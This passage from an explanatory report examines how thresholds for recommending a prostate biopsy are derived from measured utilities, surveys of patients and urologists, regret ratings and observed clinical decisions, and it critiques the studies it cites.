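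Souchek, Stacks and colleagues (2000), in *A trial for comparing methods for eliciting treatment preferences*, had 120 men with advanced prostate cancer rank eight states of health. Each man then valued the same states by two of the three methods described so far, chosen at random. The values from different methods were correlated, but their levels differed significantly. The values also often contradicted the men's own rankings, and men often valued a state with more symptoms as highly as one with fewer, or more highly. Some of the ties may come from men who would sacrifice nothing to avoid any of the states, but giving a higher value to a state with more symptoms is a mistake. Souchek and colleagues came to doubt whether the measures are valid or useful.

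### Discrete choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents make a series of choices between two or more imaginary treatments that differ in several features, picking the one they prefer each time rather than giving a number. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (van Til, Peay and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers then use the pattern of choices to work out how much of one feature people will trade for another.

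In the UK's COMPARE study, 650 men with newly diagnosed localized cancer would on average give up 0.68 percentage points of survival for each extra point of urinary function, and 0.28 for each extra point of erectile function. *Metastatic prostate cancer men’s attitudes towards treatment of the local tumour*, the protocol for a newer experiment, reports these results in its review of earlier ones. Suppose treatment A gives a man a 95% chance of survival and an 80% chance of good urinary function, and treatment B gives him 90% for both. The average man in the study would choose B, because he would give up as many as 6.8 points of survival for the ten extra points of urinary function, and B requires him to give up only five.

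A threshold depends only on a ratio, so rates of exchange like these are almost the ratio used in the formula. But they hold only if people weigh every feature and trade at a constant rate, and in a long series of choices many respondents consider only one or two features. Wording also matters, as people usually give more weight to "ten in 100 men leak urine" than to "90 in 100 men stay dry", though both describe the same treatment.

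Incontinence was rated worse than impotence in both the time trade-off and COMPARE, but the gap was much smaller in the time trade-off. In COMPARE's choice experiment, urinary function mattered about 2.4 times as much as erections. In Sommers and colleagues' time trade-off data, the loss of utility from incontinence was only 1.2 times the loss from impotence. The questions differed slightly, so the difference in results can't be due to the method alone.

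### How bad is a biopsy?

Shankar, Maturen and colleagues (2019), in *Temporary Health Impact of Prostate MRI and Transrectal Prostate Biopsy*, telephoned 110 men one to three days after they had an MRI scan (half the men) or a transrectal biopsy (the other half). All were under active surveillance for known low-grade cancer. The researchers converted the men's answers to a seven-question index of pain, fear, embarrassment and after-effects into utilities, which averaged 0.95 for the scan and 0.82 for the biopsy.

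The biggest difference was in pain during the test, which the men rated 2.6 for biopsy and 1.3 for MRI on a scale from 1 (no impact) to 5 (extreme). They rated fear beforehand 2.1 for biopsy and 1.4 for MRI. Both tests had almost no effect on their state of mind afterwards. When the interviewers asked the biopsy patients for the best part of the test, the most common answer was leaving when it was over. The men were mostly white, well educated and patients of one Michigan hospital. Those in the biopsy group had all had a biopsy before, and a man facing his first may be more frightened. Only five of the 110 men knew their results when they answered, so the 0.82 leaves out the relief or distress of a diagnosis.

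It is also unclear how long the utility of 0.82 lasts. Shankar and colleagues compare it with the PRECISION trial, in which biopsy made very little difference to men's scores on a general health questionnaire 24 hours after testing (0.89 for a standard biopsy and 0.91 for MRI with or without biopsy).

Models of prostate screening mostly use a value of 0.90. A widely used model by Heijnsdijk and colleagues has this figure, according to *Cost-effectiveness of prostate cancer screening* (Sanghera, Coast and colleagues, 2018). *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Prostate Health Index in Decision Making*, an evaluation of a blood test, also uses 0.90 and applies it for three weeks. Much of this agreement comes from copying. *Systematic Review of Cost-Effectiveness Models in Prostate Cancer* counts nine studies that took all their utilities from Heijnsdijk and colleagues, who had assembled theirs from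 earlier studies that used four different methods and asked patients, experts and the public. None of the models in the systematic review fully justified its choice of values.

### Utilities for cancer and the side effects of treatment

Sommers and colleagues surveyed 167 men from four teaching-hospital clinics in the Boston area. All had recently learned that they had localized prostate cancer, and none had yet been treated. Most were imagining the health states below, although more than a third already had erection problems.

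| State | Mean utility | Range from the 10th to the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Impotence | 0.923 | 0.70 to 1 |
| Incontinence | 0.906 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Bowel problems | 0.859 | 0.50 to 1 |
| Metastatic cancer | 0.651 | 0.20 to 1 |

The variation among the men is more striking than the mean utilities. A tenth of them would give up at least three of their ten years to avoid impotence, and many others would give up nothing. Some of this variation makes sense. Men who had sex at least once a week gave impotence a utility about 0.08 or 0.09 lower than sexually inactive men did. Men who had lost a friend or relative to a cancer other than prostate cancer gave metastatic disease a utility 0.13 lower than other men did. Older men gave lower utilities to all four states.

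Other studies found losses of similar size. In *Patient and community preferences for outcomes in prostate cancer*, sexual problems lowered patients' utility by 0.08 to 0.14, urinary problems by 0.06 to 0.13 and bowel problems by 0.01 to 0.13. The economic models that Sanghera and colleagues reviewed use utilities from about 0.5 to 0.9 for advanced disease, partly because they define advanced disease differently. In a study cited in *Bayesian Multiparameter Evidence Synthesis to Inform Decision Making*, men who died of prostate cancer had a mean utility of 0.538 over their last 12 months. That figure comes from the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire on which patients report their problems. Researchers then look up the utility that members of the public have given to that combination of problems.

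### Whose values should count

In *Preferences for Prostate Cancer Outcomes* (2016), Gries, Regier and colleagues asked men with prostate cancer, men at risk of it and members of the public to use the standard gamble to value the same 18 descriptions of life with the disease.

| Group | Number of people | Lowest and highest mean utility |
|---|---|---|
| Men with prostate cancer | 43 | 0.46 to 0.85 |
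| Men at risk | 40 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| General public | 49 | 0.32 to 0.81 |

The patients thought the states less bad than the others did, although *Influence of Perspective on Preferences for Prostate Cancer Outcomes* (Gries, 2014), a thesis on the same data, describes the differences as small. In *Patient and community preferences for outcomes in prostate cancer*, patients also valued their own health more highly than the public's weights for the same health would suggest. The usual explanation is that people adapt, getting used to a condition and rearranging their lives around it. Jeong and colleagues attribute the high values given by their long-term survivors to adaptation, although they acknowledge that the men who had fared worst may have died before they could take part.

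Some prefer to use patients' values because patients know what the condition is like. Gries explains that welfare economics treats the person affected as the best judge of their own welfare. Others prefer the public's values for allocating limited money, because these allow comparison between diseases and don't shift as patients adapt. Health technology agencies mostly prefer the public's values. But Sanghera and colleagues found that none of the ten screening models they reviewed followed the recommended methods, and that several mixed patients' values with the public's.

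Urologists have seen how hundreds of men fare after surgery, whereas a patient knows at most his own result. That is a reason to ask urologists too, but it doesn't seem to make them good at judging what matters to a particular man. In *Mind the gap*, Tentori, Pighin and colleagues (2018) asked urologists to estimate how much weight patients with localized prostate cancer gave to different aspects of treatment. The urologists' estimates matched the patients' own weights about as poorly as a group of architects' estimates did. In *Patients' and urologists' preferences for prostate cancer treatment*, de Bekker-Grob, Bliemer and colleagues (2013) ran a discrete choice experiment with both groups. Patients and urologists generally preferred active surveillance to immediate treatment, although anxious or depressed patients preferred treatment. But the two groups made different trade-offs between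 particular features. So a doctor could agree with his patient about the best option and still misjudge the risk at which the patient would change his mind.

In a decision about one man's biopsy, his own values should count most, but he has to value health states he has never been in. If he imagines incontinence as worse than most men eventually find it, he will underestimate the benefit of finding and treating a cancer, and his threshold will be too high. Survivors' answers can inform his own, though they shouldn't replace them. It is also feasible to ask men around the time of biopsy. Saigal, Gornbein and colleagues (2001), in *Predictors of utilities for health states in early stage prostate cancer*, recruited 401 men who were having a biopsy for suspected cancer and asked them about the side effects of treatment.

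### From measured utilities to a threshold

The harm of a biopsy lasts weeks and the harm of a missed cancer can last for years or shorten life, so the utilities alone are not comparable. *Assessment of harms, benefits, and cost‐effectiveness of prostate cancer screening*, a simulation of 230 screening programmes, uses the standard solution of multiplying the loss of utility by the time it lasts. For a biopsy with a utility of 0.90 for three weeks, the loss is 0.10 × 21 days, or 2.1 days of full health. Mistakenly applying the 0.90 to the 15 years a man might have left would make the loss a year and a half.

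The utilities used by Heijnsdijk and colleagues cover all the relevant outcomes, so a threshold can be calculated from them with some medical assumptions. Suppose that, among men without high-grade cancer, a biopsy finds low-grade cancer in a quarter, who then spend seven years under active surveillance at a utility of 0.97. The average loss across all men without high-grade cancer is 0.03 × 7 years × 25%, or about 19 days per man. Adding two days for the biopsy itself makes H about 21 days.

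Suppose that all men with high-grade cancer have surgery if a biopsy finds the cancer, and that none do otherwise. Suppose also that surgery spares 20 in every 100 from metastatic disease, which would have meant three years at a utility of 0.60 followed by death five years early. Each man spared gains 3 × 0.40 + 5, or 6.2 years, so the average gain across all these men is 1.24 years. But surgery also lowers every man's quality of life. His utility is 0.67 for two months, 0.77 for the rest of the first year and 0.95 for the next nine years, a total loss of 0.70 years. B is the difference, 0.54 years or about 198 days.

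The threshold is H ÷ (B + H), or 21 ÷ (198 + 21), which is 9.7%. This is close to Vickers's 10%, but mostly by luck, since different assumptions about surgery would have given a different threshold. The man with an 8% risk is slightly below the threshold, so he should wait.

The low-grade cancers account for nine tenths of the harm. If the only harm were the biopsy itself, the threshold would be about 1%. The next table shows the effect of replacing one of the original values with one from another study or method.

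| Value replaced | H (days) | B (days) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 198 | 9.7% |
| Biopsy: 0.82 (Shankar and colleagues, testing index) | 23 | 198 | 10.4% |
| Metastatic disease: 0.651 (Sommers and colleagues, time trade-off) | 21 | 187 | 10.2% |
| Active surveillance: 0.92 (a US model, standard gamble) | 53 | 198 | 21% |
| Years 2 to 10 after surgery: 0.934 (Jeong and colleagues, standard gamble) | 21 | 146 | 12.7% |
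| Years 2 to 10 after surgery: 0.866 (the same answers, corrected) | 21 | −78 | None |

The threshold barely depends on the utility of the biopsy and is much more sensitive to small losses that last for years. Lowering the utility of surveillance from 0.97 to 0.92, the figure that Sanghera and colleagues report from the US model, more than doubles the threshold. In the last row, surgery does more harm than good on average, so no risk of cancer would be high enough to justify a biopsy that leads to it.

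That row is exaggerated because it uses full health as the alternative to life after surgery. Men in their seventies without prostate cancer are not in full health either, and a consistent analyst would correct the other utilities too. Even so, the same men's answers lead to a threshold of 13% or to no threshold at all, depending on a statistical correction over which experts can reasonably disagree.

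The estimated benefit of a whole screening programme is just as sensitive to the utilities. In *Quality-of-Life Effects of Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening* (2012), Heijnsdijk and colleagues measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equivalent to one year in full health. Their main estimate was a gain of 56 QALYs, 23% less than the gain in years of life alone, but the range was from a loss of 21 to a gain of 97. *Look to More Evidence Before Drawing the Line*, in The Hospitalist, describes an accompanying editorial by the physician Harold Sox. He concluded that screening could help or hurt a man depending on how he values the health states he may later face. Sox wanted guidelines to stop recommending for or against screening until more was known about those values.

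### Whether measured preferences reach the clinic

Measuring a patient's preferences doesn't guarantee that they affect his treatment. Sommers and colleagues compared the men's utilities with the treatments they chose and found almost no connection. The kind of specialist mattered far more. After adjustment for other differences, men who joined the study at a urologist's clinic were 67 percentage points more likely to choose surgery than those who joined at a radiation oncologist's. Some men had probably chosen their specialist because they had already chosen their treatment, and a survey of 167 men could easily miss a modest effect of preferences. But a large effect would probably have shown up.

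One remedy is to build the measurement into a tool that patients use before they decide. *Practical applications of methods to incorporate patient preferences into medical decision models* (Fusiak, Sarpari and colleagues, 2025) identified 45 publications on computerized models and aids that do this for individual patients, four of them about prostate cancer. Different preferences often led to different recommendations, as expected from the threshold formula, but this doesn't show that patients who follow the recommendations are better off. Fusiak and colleagues found that patients and clinicians had little part in developing the tools, and called for more testing in real clinics.

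*Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool* (Wickramasekera, 2025) examined 22 tools with a built-in choice experiment. Sixteen showed patients how much weight they gave each feature of treatment, but only five ranked the treatments by how well they matched those weights. Developers had used more than 40 different outcomes to evaluate the tools, so it is difficult to tell which ones work. Twenty of the tools compared treatments, one was for lung cancer screening and one helped patients raise their worries with a doctor, but none was for deciding about a prostate biopsy.

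There is good evidence that decision aids in general improve patients' knowledge and make them less conflicted about the choice. Wickramasekera cites 209 studies. It is less certain that adding a formal measurement of preferences helps. Van Til and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of such measurements, only nine of them randomized trials. Patients mostly liked the exercises, though some found them complicated. The evidence on whether the exercises improved decisions was limited and mixed. The comparison groups also differed, with patients given a simpler exercise, another preference method, information alone, or usual care. All three reviews rest on searches from 2023, so they can't show whether more recent tools do better.

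## Surveys: asking people for their threshold

Calculating a threshold from measured utilities requires many assumptions. Asking people for their threshold directly is much quicker. Researchers ask either "At what risk of high-grade cancer would you have a biopsy?", which people answer with a percentage, or "How many biopsies would you accept to find one high-grade cancer?", which they answer with a whole number.

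In both cases the respondent weighs the harms and benefits in his head. He may consider the pain, the infections, the low-grade cancers and the chance that treatment will help, or only one of these. This saves the researcher a lot of work, but the researcher can't tell what the respondent considered, so an odd answer is hard to interpret.

### Converting between the two questions

Someone who would accept at most N biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 1 ÷ N and thinks a missed cancer is N − 1 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

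| Most biopsies accepted to find one cancer | Unnecessary biopsies among them | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 9 | 10% |
| 21 | 20 | 4.8% |

Vickers asked his colleagues, who treat urological cancers at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, the number-of-biopsies question. They settled on about ten, according to UroToday's *AUA 2017* (2017), which reports his lecture to American urologists. He added that a doctor might accept only 4 unnecessary biopsies per cancer in older men but 20 in younger, healthy ones, which gives thresholds of 20% and 4.8%. The 10% in his published examples matches his colleagues' answer, but an informal poll at one cancer hospital is weak evidence.

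The lecture also included an example of why the number matters. Suppose that biopsies in 1,000 men with a raised PSA find 250 high-grade cancers, and the other 750 biopsies are unnecessary. If doctors do a biopsy only when a new blood marker is positive, they find 225 cancers and do 400 unnecessary biopsies. Using the marker therefore avoids 350 unnecessary biopsies but misses 25 cancers, which is 14 biopsies avoided for each cancer missed. A doctor who would do no more than 9 unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer should use the marker, while one who would do 20 should offer every man a biopsy.

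The wording can be misunderstood in two ways. A doctor who answers "four" may mean four biopsies in all (25%) or four unnecessary ones (20%). He may also report what he usually finds instead of the most he would accept. For example, a urologist might biopsy everyone with a raised PSA and find one cancer in every four biopsies. If he answers "four", he seems to have a threshold of 25%, although he might be willing to do ten biopsies to find one cancer among the men at lowest risk. It would be clearer to ask about a group of men who all have the same risk.

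### Answers from men at a urology clinic

Researchers asked 103 men aged 45 to 75 at a urology clinic what percentage chance of high-grade cancer would lead them to have a biopsy. The men had first received a summary of the procedure, its risks and its benefits. The median answer was 25%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 50%.

The median threshold of 25% implies that missing a high-grade cancer is 3 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The ratio is 9 to 1 at the lower quartile, a threshold of 10%, and 1 to 1 at the upper quartile, a threshold of 50%. So about a quarter of the men gave answers implying that an unnecessary biopsy is at least as bad as missing a high-grade cancer. Under the assumptions of the previous section, finding such a cancer was worth about 198 days of full health. For a man who agreed with that value, a threshold of 25% would imply that an unnecessary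 biopsy is as bad as losing 66 days of full health, and a threshold of 50% would imply a loss of 198 days. The estimate of this loss from measured utilities was 21 days.

At least half of these men gave answers above 20%, the most that Vickers and colleagues consider reasonable. Some may have had good reason to, since a man who doubts that early treatment would help him sees little benefit in finding a cancer, so the formula gives him a high threshold. But people also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and some of the men may have thought the question was whether cancer was more likely than not. Many of the answers of 50% probably came about in these ways and are weak evidence of how the men valued the outcomes.

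Men who had already had prostate cancer gave a mean threshold of 19%, against 32% for the others, and men who had already had a biopsy gave 23%, against 33%. Race, education and employment made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that men with a history of cancer or biopsy worry more about the disease. A biopsy may also be less unpleasant than men expect, which would fit the UK trial in which more than half of the participants said that another one would be no problem. Or the cause may run the other way, since men who are willing to have a biopsy at a low risk are more likely to have had one. A survey at a single point in time can't separate these explanations.

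About three quarters of the men named a threshold of 10% or more, so most would wait at 8%, the risk of the man with the clear scan. The doctors in New York would also advise him to wait, but their typical threshold was less than half the men's. The two groups also answered differently worded questions, so this difference doesn't prove that doctors and patients want different things.

People who build risk models also have to choose thresholds, and some choose values close to the men's median. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings* tests thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30% for a model that combines scan results with PSA. Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% avoided 21 more biopsies but missed 6 more cancers of grade group 2 or above. The other 15 biopsies were unnecessary, so the higher threshold avoided 2.5 unnecessary biopsies for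 each cancer it missed. A man with a threshold of 25% would reject that exchange, because he would accept up to 3 unnecessary biopsies to avoid missing one cancer. A man who really meant 50% would accept only 1, so he would prefer the higher threshold.

### Asking how many cancers a test may miss

Another survey approached the problem from the side of the test. Researchers in Toronto asked 130 men under active surveillance, who have repeat biopsies every few years, about a non-invasive test that could replace them. What false-negative rate would they accept? The researchers also asked 104 specialists in urological cancer, most of them in the United States. (Only 15.5% of the specialists they approached replied.)

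People can easily mistake the false-negative rate, the proportion of cancers that a test misses, for a threshold. A man deciding about a biopsy needs to know how likely he is to have cancer after a negative result, which also depends on how common the cancer is and how many healthy men test negative.

Suppose 1,000 men, 20% of whom have a significant cancer, take a test with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40%. The test detects 190 of the 200 cancers and misses 10. Of the 800 men without a significant cancer, 320 test negative. So 10 of the 330 men with negative results have a significant cancer, a risk of 3%. If half of the 1,000 men had a significant cancer, the same test would miss 25 cancers and give 225 negative results, and the risk after a negative test would be 11%. A man with a threshold of 10% could skip the biopsy in the first group but should have it in the second, although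 the false-negative rate is 5% in both.

The next table sets the answers beside the risks they would imply for a test with a specificity of 40%.

| Highest false-negative rate accepted | Patients | Specialists | Risk after a negative test if 20% have cancer | Risk if 50% have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 3% | 11% | 33% |
| 10% | 21% | 37% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 5% | 30% | 38% | 3.0% | 11% |
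| 1% | 18% | 13% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 3% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Would not give up biopsy for such a test | 9% | 7% | | |

If 20% of the men had cancer, most of these answers would correspond to a risk of 6% or less, far below the 25% from the urology clinic. If half had cancer, an answer of 10% would correspond to a risk of 20%. Without the missing figures, we can't tell whether the two surveys agree.

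The researchers themselves confuse the false-negative rate with the negative predictive value, which is the share of negative results that are correct. They describe the strictest respondents as wanting a negative predictive value of at least 99%, but those respondents chose a false-negative rate of 1% or less. In the group where 20% have cancer, a test that misses 5% of cancers already has a negative predictive value of 97%.

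They also report no significant difference between patients and specialists (p = 0.29), but a chi-squared test on the six rows of counts they published gives p = 0.004. Patients' answers were more spread out, with more at both the lax and strict ends.

About a quarter of the patients would accept a test only if it missed no more than 1% of cancers. Biopsy misses more than that. In the UK trial, transrectal biopsy found about a tenth fewer significant cancers than transperineal biopsy. The men may not have known this, and they didn't have to give anything up to ask for a nearly perfect test. A threshold has to reflect what a person would accept in exchange for fewer missed cancers, such as more unnecessary biopsies. *Exploring Patient Views and Acceptance of Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes a more realistic planned study, in which researchers would ask men with suspected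 cancer whether they would tolerate MRI's current false-negative rate. Their answers would still need the same conversion.

### Rating regret

Many people who can't say at what probability they would act can easily say which mistake would bother them more. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010) bases its method on this. It defines regret as the difference between the utility of what happened and the utility of what would have happened if the doctor had made the choice that was right in hindsight. A doctor who fails to treat a patient with the disease regrets the lost benefit, B, while one who treats a patient without it regrets the harm, H.

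They ask the doctor to rate each mistake from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret he could feel), and calculate the threshold as:

pt = 1 ÷ (1 + regret of failing to treat ÷ regret of treating unnecessarily)

This is Pauker and Kassirer's formula with a new way of measuring B and H. Tsalatsanis and colleagues illustrate it with two hypothetical physicians considering a prostate biopsy.

| | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
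|---|---|---|
| Regret of failing to treat | 50 | 70 |
| Regret of treating unnecessarily | 10 | 60 |
| Ratio | 5 | 1.17 |
| Threshold | 16.7% | 46.2% |

If their patient has a 20% risk of cancer, Physician 1 should recommend a biopsy and Physician 2 should not. Physician 2 would regret missing a cancer *more* than Physician 1 would, but he would also be very upset about an unnecessary biopsy, and only the ratio counts. (When a doctor feels no regret at all about unnecessary treatment, the paper gives the threshold as 100%. It should be 0%, since treatment without harm is worth giving at any risk.)

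Tsalatsanis and colleagues argue that the standard gamble and the time trade-off are slow, hard to understand and prone to bias, and that a single rating scale does not capture trade-offs. Using two scales gives a ratio, which does. They also hope that regret engages both intuition and deliberate reasoning, and that people can judge a treatment as a whole without scoring each outcome separately. These hopes are reasonable, but they had not tested the method with real doctors or patients.

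As with other rating scales, respondents don't have to give anything up when they choose a rating. Small changes in a rating can also change the threshold a lot. If Physician 1 had rated an unnecessary biopsy 5 instead of 10, his threshold would be 9%, and at 15 it would be 23%. People who avoid the ends of a scale also tend to give ratings that are too close together, which pushes a low threshold up towards 50%. To express a threshold of 1%, a doctor would have to rate an unnecessary biopsy 1 and the other mistake 99.

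Regret may also differ from the loss it is used to measure. A man whose biopsy finds no cancer has been through a painful procedure, but he may feel relief rather than regret. A doctor may dread missing a cancer partly because it could lead to a complaint or lawsuit, which is not part of the patient's loss. Testing whether the regret people expect to feel predicts what they do requires studies of actual practice.

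### How much regret is acceptable

Tsalatsanis and colleagues also define *acceptable regret*, the share of the possible loss that a decision-maker could tolerate if the decision proved wrong. The expected regret of withholding a biopsy at risk p is p × B, so a doctor who could tolerate losing 5% of B can comfortably withhold the biopsy when p is 5% or lower. The expected regret of doing the biopsy is (1 − p) × H, so a doctor who could tolerate half of H can comfortably do it when p is 50% or higher.

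To find these shares, Tsalatsanis and colleagues ask the doctor to imagine 100 patients like the one in front of him, each with a 20% risk, so that 20 have cancer and 80 don't. Physician 1 would tolerate not recommending a biopsy for one of the 20 men with cancer, which is 5%. Physician 2 would tolerate unnecessary biopsies for 40 of the 80 men without cancer, which is 50%. They conclude that Physician 1 would be comfortable withholding a biopsy below a risk of 5%, and Physician 2 would be comfortable recommending one above 50%.

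This last step is doubtful. Missing one of the 20 cancers in the scenario means missing one cancer among 100 patients. If Physician 1 withheld biopsy from 100 men with a 5% risk, he would miss five cancers, not one, so the cut-off that matches his answer is 1%. By the same reasoning, Physician 2's 40 unnecessary biopsies among 100 patients match a risk of 60%. The method treats a share of the men with cancer as if it were a share of all the men. The same mistake makes false-negative rates look like thresholds.

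The idea behind acceptable regret is still sensible. A doctor might reasonably choose not to use a risk model if the regret it would prevent is smaller than a loss he would accept.

Tsalatsanis and colleagues, who include Vickers, also discussed thresholds informally with clinicians and took 10% to 40% as the reasonable range of risk of any prostate cancer for biopsy. Nine years later, Vickers and colleagues put the upper limit at 20%, but for the risk of high-grade cancer only. If half of the cancers found are high-grade, a 40% risk of any cancer is a 20% risk of high-grade cancer, and the two limits agree. Survey questions must therefore specify the type of cancer. The men at the urology clinic answered about high-grade cancer, so a broader definition can't explain why their thresholds were so high.

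### What the number means to the person who gives it

The percentage question works only if respondents understand "25%" the way the formula uses it. Koo, Brackett and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of numeracy on understanding of prostate cancer risk reduction*, gave 200 men at a general medical clinic three short problems about probability. Although nearly 60% of the men had a college degree, 56% got at least one problem wrong. A quarter couldn't work out 1% of 1,000, and half couldn't turn "1 in 1,000" into a percentage.

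The men then had to apply a figure for the benefit of PSA screening. Only 20% did so correctly, and even among those who had solved all three problems, only 36% did. None of the men who were told only that screening prevents 1 death per 1,000 men got the right answer, compared with 35% of those who were also told that 5 in 1,000 would die without screening.

Most of the mistakes men made in Koo and colleagues' study overestimated the benefit of screening. A man who overestimates the benefit of finding a cancer should want a biopsy at a lower risk, so these mistakes would not produce a median threshold of 25%. Difficulty using the percentage scale is a more likely cause.

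Asking for a number of biopsies avoids percentages but may introduce denominator neglect, which the review *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes as the tendency to focus on the number of people affected and pay too little attention to the size of the group. Someone who does this may find "one cancer in 10 biopsies" and "one cancer in 20 biopsies" about equally acceptable, although the first threshold (10%) is twice the second (5%). The review also links low numeracy to stronger framing effects, so the men who find percentages hardest may also be the most influenced by the wording. Asking the same men for both a percentage and a number of biopsies would show how far their answers agree.

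Researchers can also name a risk and ask people whether they would choose a test or treatment at that risk. The proportion who say yes at 10% have a threshold of 10% or lower. *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* reports such results for three cancers: 87% of participants chose to have a test at a 1% risk, and 89% did at 10%. Taken literally, most participants have a threshold of 1% or lower, and very few have one between 1% and 10%.

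Such low thresholds are believable for lung and pancreatic cancer, because the tests, a chest X-ray and an ultrasound or CT scan, do little harm. For bowel cancer the test was a colonoscopy, yet 81% still wanted it at a 1% risk and 89% at 10%. It is hard to believe that the typical person would have a colonoscopy at a risk below 1% but refuse a prostate biopsy until the risk reached 25%. People can easily say yes to an imaginary test, but having to name a threshold makes them think about when they would refuse.

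People respond more to the size of a risk when they can compare it with another. In *The impact of information about different absolute benefits and harms*, participants considered bowel cancer screening at three levels of risk over 15 years. At a 1% risk, 60% intended to be screened, compared with 70% at 3% and 77% at 5%. The order in which they saw the risks changed how strongly they responded, and the effect was greatest in those who saw 5% first and then 3%. A doctor who looks for a patient's threshold by trying one risk after another could therefore get a different answer depending on which risk comes first.

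Doctors have more practice with risks, but their yes-or-no answers can be just as hard to interpret. In *Variations in prostate biopsy practice*, urologists said whether they would recommend a biopsy in a series of ambiguous cases. More than 80% agreed with the guideline-based answer in only four of the cases, and only 42% did in a case that depended on the value of a free PSA test. Two urologists who disagree about such a case may have different thresholds, or they may have the same threshold and disagree about the patient's risk. To tell which, the researchers would have had to state the risk or ask each urologist to estimate it.

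## Observed practice: what doctors and patients do

Researchers can infer a threshold from doctors' decisions if they know each patient's risk. They collect decisions about patients at different levels of risk and look for the risk at which doctors treat half the time.

### From choices to a threshold

Researchers usually estimate the threshold with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no decisions. In its simplest form, the logarithm of the odds of treatment equals a + b × risk, with a and b chosen to best fit the decisions. Doctors treat half the cases when this sum is zero, so the threshold is −a ÷ b. If a is −3 and b is 25, the threshold is 12%. On the same curve, doctors treat 15% of patients with a 5% risk and 88% of those with a 20% risk.

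The 12% threshold describes the doctors as a group. Half of them might have a threshold of 8% and the other half 16%, or every doctor's threshold might vary around 12% from case to case. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities unless each doctor judges several cases.

*Decision threshold models in medical decision making* (Scarffe, Coates and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach to a four-step method that Eisenberg and Hershey published in 1983. Later researchers added the logistic curve and then ways to allow for other influences on the decision. The paper points out that regression measures thresholds but does not explain how people arrive at them.

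The method assumes that the doctor believes the risk recorded in the researcher's data. Suppose a urologist has a threshold of 10% but believes that a calculator's predictions are twice the true risk. He will start doing biopsies at a prediction of 20%, and the researcher will record 20% as his threshold. Another urologist with the same threshold may do a biopsy at a prediction of 5% because he knows that the man's father and brother had prostate cancer, which the calculator does not include. Wei and colleagues tell doctors to refine a calculator's estimate using their own experience. Written cases (vignettes) reduce the problem because the researcher controls what the doctor knows, but a doctor can still disbelieve the stated risk.

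### US and Swiss physicians

Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, gave 200 US and Swiss clinicians online vignettes and varied the probability of disease at random. The clinicians could rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. Their choices give two thresholds, one for testing and one for treating without further tests. The last column of the table is a rough calculation of the single threshold the clinicians would have had with no test available.

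| Disease and country | Test threshold | Treatment threshold | Implied threshold without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome, US | 3.8% | 76% | 26% |
| Acute coronary syndrome, Switzerland | 0.7% | 58% | 9% |
| Influenza, US | 4.5% | 55% | 19% |
| Influenza, Switzerland | 32% | 68% | 50% |

Acute coronary syndrome means a heart attack or a sudden shortage of blood to the heart that may lead to one. US physicians could order a test, and a good test makes treating without one less attractive, so the 76% doesn't mean that they considered needless treatment three times as bad as a missed heart attack. The last column assumes a free, harmless test whose sensitivity equals its specificity, so the odds at the single threshold are the square root of the product of the odds at the other two.

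On that assumption, the US answers on acute coronary syndrome fit a test that is 90% accurate, and the Swiss answers fit one that is 93% accurate. For influenza, the figures are 84% for the US and 68% for Switzerland. Doctors in the two countries presumably have access to much the same tests, so the price of a test, or how easily a doctor can get one, probably explains part of the gap. Ebell and colleagues also suspect that differences between the health systems contribute.

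Some of the differences may be due to chance. The evidence of a difference is good for the treatment threshold in acute coronary syndrome (p = 0.005) and the test threshold in influenza (p < 0.001), but weaker for the other two comparisons in the table (p = 0.107 and 0.11). Results from the vignettes about urinary infections and clots in the leg were hard to interpret, perhaps because of poor wording.

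### Which theory predicts doctors' decisions?

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested whether doctors behave as if they had thresholds and, if so, which formula best predicts those thresholds. They gave six vignettes to each of 41 people, all but two of them practising physicians. Three vignettes were about a suspected clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism), always with a probability of 50%, and three were about acute myeloid leukaemia that might return. For each disease, the ratio of benefit to harm was low in one vignette, middling in another and high in the third.

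They compared three models:

- The expected utility model is Pauker and Kassirer's formula with benefits and harms from the medical literature.
- The regret model is the same formula with each doctor's own ratings of regret, collected on two scales as in the previous section.
- The dual-process model combines the two. It rests on the theory that people think both intuitively and deliberately.

The dual-process threshold is:

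T × [1 + γ ÷ (2 × (1 − γ)) × (H₁ ÷ H₂) × (1 − B₁ ÷ H₁)]

T is the expected utility threshold, H₂ is the published harm, and B₁ and H₁ are the doctor's regret over failing to treat and over treating needlessly. The doctor's threshold falls below T if he would regret failing to treat more than treating needlessly, and rises above T if he would regret treating needlessly more. The weight of intuition, γ, runs from 0 to 1. Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate it by dividing the distance between the regret threshold and T by T, and cap the result at 1. A doctor whose regret threshold is at least twice T is therefore treated as deciding entirely by intuition.

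The last three columns show how many of the 41 decisions each model predicted correctly.

| Vignette | Chose to treat | Expected utility | Regret | Dual-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, middling ratio | 40 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Embolism, low ratio | 16 | 16 | 31 | 30 |
| Embolism, high ratio | 41 | 41 | 37 | 30 |
| Leukaemia, middling ratio | 27 | 27 | 33 | 35 |
| Leukaemia, low ratio | 8 | 8 | 25 | 40 |
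| Leukaemia, high ratio | 36 | 36 | 23 | 33 |
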